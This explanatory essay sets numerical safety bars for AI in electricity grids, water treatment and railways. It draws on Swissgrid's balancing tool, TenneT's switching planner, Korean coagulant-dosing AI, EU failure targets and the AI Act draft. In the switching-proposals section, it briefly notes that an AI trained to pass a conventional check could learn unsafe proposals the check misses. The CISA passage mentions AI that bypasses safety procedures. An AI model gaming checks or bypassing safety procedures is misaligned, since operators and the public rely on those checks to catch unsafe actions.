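In February 2021, a winter storm cut off power to millions of people in Texas. The official count of 246 deaths from the storm includes road accidents and falls on ice. In Milwaukee in 1993, a parasite got through a water treatment works and made about 400,000 people ill. Deaths are always irreversible, but neither disaster left land that people could not go back to, so there is less reason to give accidents like these extra weight for permanent damage.

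The safe state matters most when designing a guard. A guard on a train can respond to almost any doubt by applying the brakes, although stopping in a burning tunnel would be a mistake. Many waterworks can close for some hours and supply customers from reservoirs. Nobody can switch off a national grid as a precaution, because a blackout is the accident the guard is meant to prevent. Operators can cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, but this harms those who lose power. A guard in a grid control room therefore needs a working alternative to switch to, as the feedwater guard does.

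Grids also provide far more cases to learn from. One example is redispatch, which means ordering power stations to change their output so that no line overloads. Swissgrid (2025), which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, quotes a specialist who says his colleagues needed redispatch about once a year twenty years ago and now need it several times a day. At three times a day, an operator would collect about 1,100 cases a year. If an AI handled them all without an error for just under three years, that record could support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that it makes at most 1 error in 1,000 cases.

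### Two rules for the grid

Grid operators follow the n-1 principle, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any one component, such as a line or a transformer. Swissgrid describes this principle as essential to security. Suppose two parallel lines supply a town and each can carry 100 megawatts. If the town needs 120 megawatts, each line carries 60, but the loss of one would overload the other. The operator may therefore send at most 100 megawatts through the pair.

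This rule doesn't include a failure rate. It treats a line that fails every month the same as one that fails every 50 years, and it doesn't account for a storm that brings down two lines together. Its advantage is that a computer can check it every few minutes without anyone having to estimate a probability.

Under a separate standard for generating capacity, American planners aim to have enough power stations that demand exceeds supply on no more than one day in ten years. *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011), a rule from the federal energy regulator, FERC, required planners in one region to assess and document their supplies against that criterion.

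In a 2026 filing to the US Department of Energy, the Attorney General of Washington gives two readings of the phrase "one day in ten years": 0.1 shortages a year, or 2.4 hours of shortage a year. If a typical shortage lasts three hours, the second reading allows 0.8 shortages a year, eight times as many as the first.

An average also counts a two-hour shortage and a three-day one as one event each. The Texas grid operator ERCOT's *Reliability Standard* (2024) therefore adds a limit on size: a shortage must not exceed the demand that operators can safely rotate by cutting off districts in turn. The Texas Administrative Code also limits duration to 12 hours. *Evolving planning criteria for a sustainable power grid* (2026) calls the old criterion insufficient now that supply and demand vary more. It describes newer thresholds based on the energy customers go without. Anything above 0.002 per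 cent of annual demand is rated as high risk, which is equivalent to cutting everyone off for about ten minutes a year.

None of these shortage limits would detect a bad switching decision, because they measure whether there is enough power, not whether it can reach people. Robb (2026), testifying to Congress for the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, said that about a million people lost power during Winter Storm Fern because of damage to local networks. Operators of the main grid did not need to cut anyone off, so those outages would not count as a shortage. An AI that forecasts demand needs a bar based on the shortage standard, while an AI that operates switches needs one based on n-1.

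### An AI that balances the Swiss grid

Generation and demand have to match at every moment to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When they don't, Swissgrid buys control energy, paying power stations to produce more or less at short notice. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner describes how an AI tool called Optimizer Autopilot took over this job between January and May 2025. It predicts the imbalance, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval. Operators regularly check the results.

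Swissgrid's documents differ on how independent the tool is. Steiner's article and the project page describe it as fully automatic, but Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025* describes it as making recommendations. The tool could fall in a different region of the nuclear regulators' grading scheme depending on which description is correct.

In its annual report, Swissgrid credits the tool with saving tens of millions of francs. Procurement costs fell from 684.5 million francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025, a drop that Swissgrid (2026) attributes mainly to the tool and better purchasing. The grid was available 100 per cent of the time in 2025, but this is weak evidence about the AI. Swissgrid reports that 2025 was calmer than 2024, and a grid can go many years without a major failure however its control energy is bought.

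The order in which Swissgrid uses its reserves provides some protection. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, a slower, manually activated reserve comes first, and a faster automatic one is kept for critical situations. If the AI orders 100 megawatts too much, the automatic reserve can offset the excess. The mistake then costs money and leaves 100 megawatts less for a real emergency, such as the sudden loss of a power station. Swissgrid could set a bar for how much of the automatic reserve the AI's errors use up, for instance by limiting the hours per year in which they use more than a tenth of it. It could count those hours within months.

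Steiner also reports that control-room staff were sceptical at first and hardly used the tool, so the company brought in interns to help raise usage. The project's goal became the highest possible usage rate. That makes sense for a tool that saves money, but it gives staff a reason to leave the tool on when they have doubts.

### Ten thousand switching proposals

Operators can also relieve an overloaded line by changing the connections inside substations, which sends the power along a different route. Suppose that an AI proposes 10,000 such changes a year and 1 per cent of them are unsafe. A conventional program calculates the resulting flows and blocks the unsafe proposals, but misses one in 10,000 of them. The number of unsafe actions that reach the grid is then

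10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 a year, or one a century

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 years |
| 2% of proposals are unsafe | 1 in 50 years |
| Every proposal is unsafe | 1 a year |
| The check misses 1 unsafe proposal in 100 | 1 a year |
| 1 unsafe proposal in 100 results from wrong data that the check also uses | 1 a year |
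| There is no check | 100 a year |

The most important assumption is that the check will miss only one in 10,000 of the unsafe proposals *this AI* makes. A small overlap between the AI's errors and the check's could do at least as much damage as the AI being wrong every time. For example, if a record shows a switch as closed when it is open, both programs calculate the flows as if it were closed. The overlap could also grow if engineers train the AI to produce proposals that pass, because training would then reward unsafe proposals that the check misses.

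By the 3/*n* rule, the check would have to block 30,000 unsafe proposals in a row to support the figure of one in 10,000. The AI makes only 100 such proposals a year, so engineers would have to generate the rest in a simulator and use a more thorough calculation to decide which were unsafe.

An unsafe action does not always cause a blackout. Suppose it leaves the grid unable to survive the loss of one particular line for six hours. If that line fails once in five years, the chance that it fails during those six hours is about 1 in 7,300. The chance is much higher in a storm, which is also when operators do a lot of switching. If the action overloads a line immediately, other lines may start to trip within minutes. A company should therefore set one bar for actions that leave the grid vulnerable to a later failure and another for actions that overload a line immediately.

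TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, already has a similar tool. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it searches for ways to reconfigure nine substations for the next day. The tool screens all the permitted arrangements with a fast approximate calculation and narrows them down to 20 or 30 plans. The control room's existing program then calculates each plan in full, including the effects of losing any one component. The operator chooses the plan. Fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent.

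TenneT limited the search program even though it is not an opaque model. The first version offers a fixed shortlist, which engineers update about once a month after going through new plans with the operators. A new set every day would have taken too long to calculate and too long for operators to understand. A shortlist also lets engineers examine a few plans closely rather than rush through 10,000. The shared-data problem from the table also arises in this working control room. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data usually contain errors, and they list a second check against real-time data as a future improvement.

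Other developers' tools would leave operators less time for checking. LF Energy (2026) scheduled a talk for a September 2026 summit on reinforcement-learning agents that propose switching actions immediately after a fault, because manual methods cannot always keep up. These agents also leave the decision to the operator, but an operator with two minutes to act is more likely to approve whatever the agent proposes.

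### Drinking water

Water regulators mostly set limits on the water itself, whatever controls the treatment. In the United States, a plant that filters river or lake water must normally keep its cloudiness at or below 0.3 NTU, the standard unit, in 95 per cent of each month's samples, and must never exceed 1 NTU. The particles that make water cloudy can shield microbes from disinfectant and show that the filters are letting things through. A plant that samples every four hours takes about 180 samples a month, so nine may exceed 0.3 NTU. The American rules grew out of a goal of at most one infection by the parasite *Giardia* per 10,000 people a year, or 100 a year in a city of a million.

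Because sensors measure the water's cloudiness continuously, an owner can detect a bad AI decision much sooner than the feedwater network's owner could. But meeting the limits does not guarantee that water is safe. Milwaukee's treated water met the standards of the time while it was making people ill, and regulators later tightened the standards.

The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology has tested AI on one of the more delicate jobs in water treatment, choosing the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that the treatment works can remove them. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that seven AI models predict the best dose every hour, and a digital twin of the works tests each prediction before the real equipment uses it. Over 12 weeks of official verification in 2025, the system used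 6.88 per cent less coagulant on average, and the water's turbidity stayed at 1 NTU or less.

The twelve-week trial covered about 2,000 hourly doses. Even if all of them were safe, that would rule out only a rate above 13 dangerous doses a year, at 95 per cent confidence. The American standard sets 1 NTU as a ceiling and has a lower everyday limit, so the published figure alone would not show that the water met the standard. The trial is better evidence that the AI saves chemicals than that it is safe. The institute plans more trials with different kinds of raw water.

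K-water, South Korea's state water company, has gone further at its Hwaseong plant, which has run with AI since 2022. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, published by the Blue Dot Network, an international certification scheme for infrastructure, reports 14 per cent less chemical use and 10 per cent less power use. It also says that the system adjusts by itself to sudden changes, such as muddy water after heavy rain, and so removes the need for manual intervention in a crisis. A safety assessor would examine that claim most closely, because during extreme rain the water is least like the training data, and staff who no longer set doses by hand would be least ready to take over.

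### Railways

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets numerical bars for European railway equipment. Where a function's failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, with many deaths, the failure must be "highly improbable", which means it happens at most once in a billion operating hours. Where an accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the failure must be "improbable", or at most once in 10 million hours. Makers who show that their equipment meets the relevant bar don't have to reduce that risk further.

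Suppose a country has 2,000 trains that each run for 5,000 hours a year. If their braking function failed dangerously once in a billion hours, there would be one such failure somewhere in the country every 100 years. To demonstrate that rate from operation alone, the railway would need to run for 300 years without a failure. One failure in a billion hours is the strictest end of SIL 4, so a neural network cannot meet it by itself.

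These are design targets for technical systems, and the regulation separates them from the railway's overall risk. Railways measure overall risk by counting casualties. Northern Ireland's Department for Infrastructure, for example, compares five years of casualty figures with targets for six groups, including passengers, level crossing users and trespassers. An AI supplier cannot use a good national safety record to excuse equipment that misses its design target.

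Whether an AI has to meet the target depends on whether other equipment would prevent an accident if the AI made a mistake. When an AI decides which train goes first through a junction, conventional equipment called the interlocking still prevents signals from sending two trains onto the same track, so a poor choice by the AI makes passengers late. An AI that watches for people or fallen trees ahead of a driverless train doesn't have this protection, because the interlocking can't detect them.

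Research on AI for railway control concentrates on the first kind. AI4REALNET, a European project that also covers electricity and air traffic, is developing methods for three arrangements: people in full control, people and AI learning from each other, and AI in full control. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes this work up to September 2025, when it was still research and not in normal operation.

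The best-known public trial was a 2020 simulator competition that Swiss Federal Railways helped to organise. Teams had to direct large numbers of trains around breakdowns without deadlock. A conventional planning program won, ahead of all the reinforcement-learning entries, and could plan collision-free routes for thousands of trains within minutes. AI has improved greatly since then, so the ranking may not hold today. But a railway with a conventional planner that good should ask what a neural network would add before working out how to prove the network safe.

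### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for comment in May, would apply this only where the AI directly protects the physical infrastructure and a national government has designated its operator as a critical entity. The draft would exclude software that only improves efficiency or gives information, and software used solely for cybersecurity.

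| High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|
| Water pressure sensor that uses AI | Forecasts of electricity demand |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Forecasts of grid imbalance |
| Detection of anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Detection of anomalies for a grid operator to check |
| Adjustment of traffic lights | Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines |

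The two entries on anomalies are hard to tell apart, and a supplier could find support in the draft for either answer. The exclusion of imbalance forecasts is also debatable. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in these forecasts could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but sees no direct link to harm. In the earlier reactor example, though, an AI that cut turbine maintenance had no direct link to harm either, and it added more risk than the feedwater network did.

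Under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The high-risk duties may therefore not apply at all to an AI backed up by a good conventional check. This is reasonable if the check works, but the switching example shows how much depends on it. Without those duties, the Act would not require the AI's supplier to examine whether the check works.

This category does not include safety components in nuclear energy production, so it would not cover the feedwater network, though it could cover AI in a nuclear station's electrical equipment. Railway products come under a separate list of product laws, and the Act's requirements apply to them mainly through later changes to the railway rules.

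The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment delayed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply to infrastructure from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products on the separate list from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management for AI suppliers.

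The Act sets no numerical limit on risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks to a level they judge acceptable, achieve appropriate accuracy and make human oversight possible. A water company could comply with every article and still not know whether one dangerous dose in ten years is too many. It would have to get that limit from water law or work it out from the harm such a dose would cause.

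### What American agencies advise

American operators have guidance instead of a general AI law. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes from the US cybersecurity agency, together with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and switches. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the four principles:

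- understand AI and the particular risks it brings to such equipment;
- consider carefully where to use it, and protect the data;
- set up governance, with continuous testing and audits;
- build in safety and security, including human oversight and plans for incidents that involve AI.

None of these is a failure rate. The guidance mentions models that drift as a process changes and AI that bypasses safety procedures, and an operator can test for both. For example, a waterworks could compare the AI's dose with a standard formula every day and return to the formula if the gap stays above 10 per cent for a week. The agencies leave the choice of threshold to the operator.

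### One model at many utilities

K-water plans to extend Hwaseong's AI to 43 waterworks and expects this to save about 9.5 billion won a year. Busan is also starting an AI waterworks project, and Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) lists the same four main functions as Hwaseong's, though the software may differ. According to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025), K-water has agreed to develop language models for the water industry with OpenAI. Sharing a model makes sense because each plant benefits from the others' data and a small town could not afford its own.

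Suppose each of the 43 plants makes one dangerous dosing error every 100 years on average, the most the bar allows. If the errors are independent, one plant has an error about every 2.3 years, and its neighbours can send tankers and bottled water. If all the errors come from the shared model's response to one kind of weather, and that weather covers the whole country, all 43 plants fail in the same week once every 100 years on average. At 100,000 customers per plant, 4.3 million people then need water from somewhere else, and no neighbouring plant can send any.

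The average number of errors per plant is the same in both cases, so an inspector who visited the plants one by one would pass them all. Even if only one error in 20 were shared, all 43 plants would fail together once in 2,000 years. If the country could accept such a failure only once in 10,000 years, the bar for shared errors at each plant would have to be 100 times stricter than the site's own bar.

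The same problem can exhaust the grid's reserves. Continental Europe keeps 3,000 megawatts of its fastest reserve, enough to cover the loss of its two largest generating units. In 2025, eight European operators, including Swissgrid, formed an alliance to pool research. They have not announced a common forecasting model, but suppose they used one and a typical bad forecast left each operator 400 megawatts short. Independent errors of that size would usually partly cancel out, leaving a total shortfall of about 1,100 megawatts (400 × √8). If unexpected cloud made the shared model wrong everywhere at once, the shortfall would be 3,200 megawatts.

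Operators can reduce the overlap without giving up the shared model. They can install each update at one plant a month before the others, which limits the damage from faults that show up quickly, but not from those that appear only in a rare storm. They can also leave some plants on conventional control. The supplier can spot a pattern more easily than any one site, and the AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. But somebody with authority over the whole network has to set the bar for simultaneous failures. Grid planners could begin by treating a shared model as a single component under the n-1 rule and checking whether the grid can still supply power when the model fails everywhere at once.
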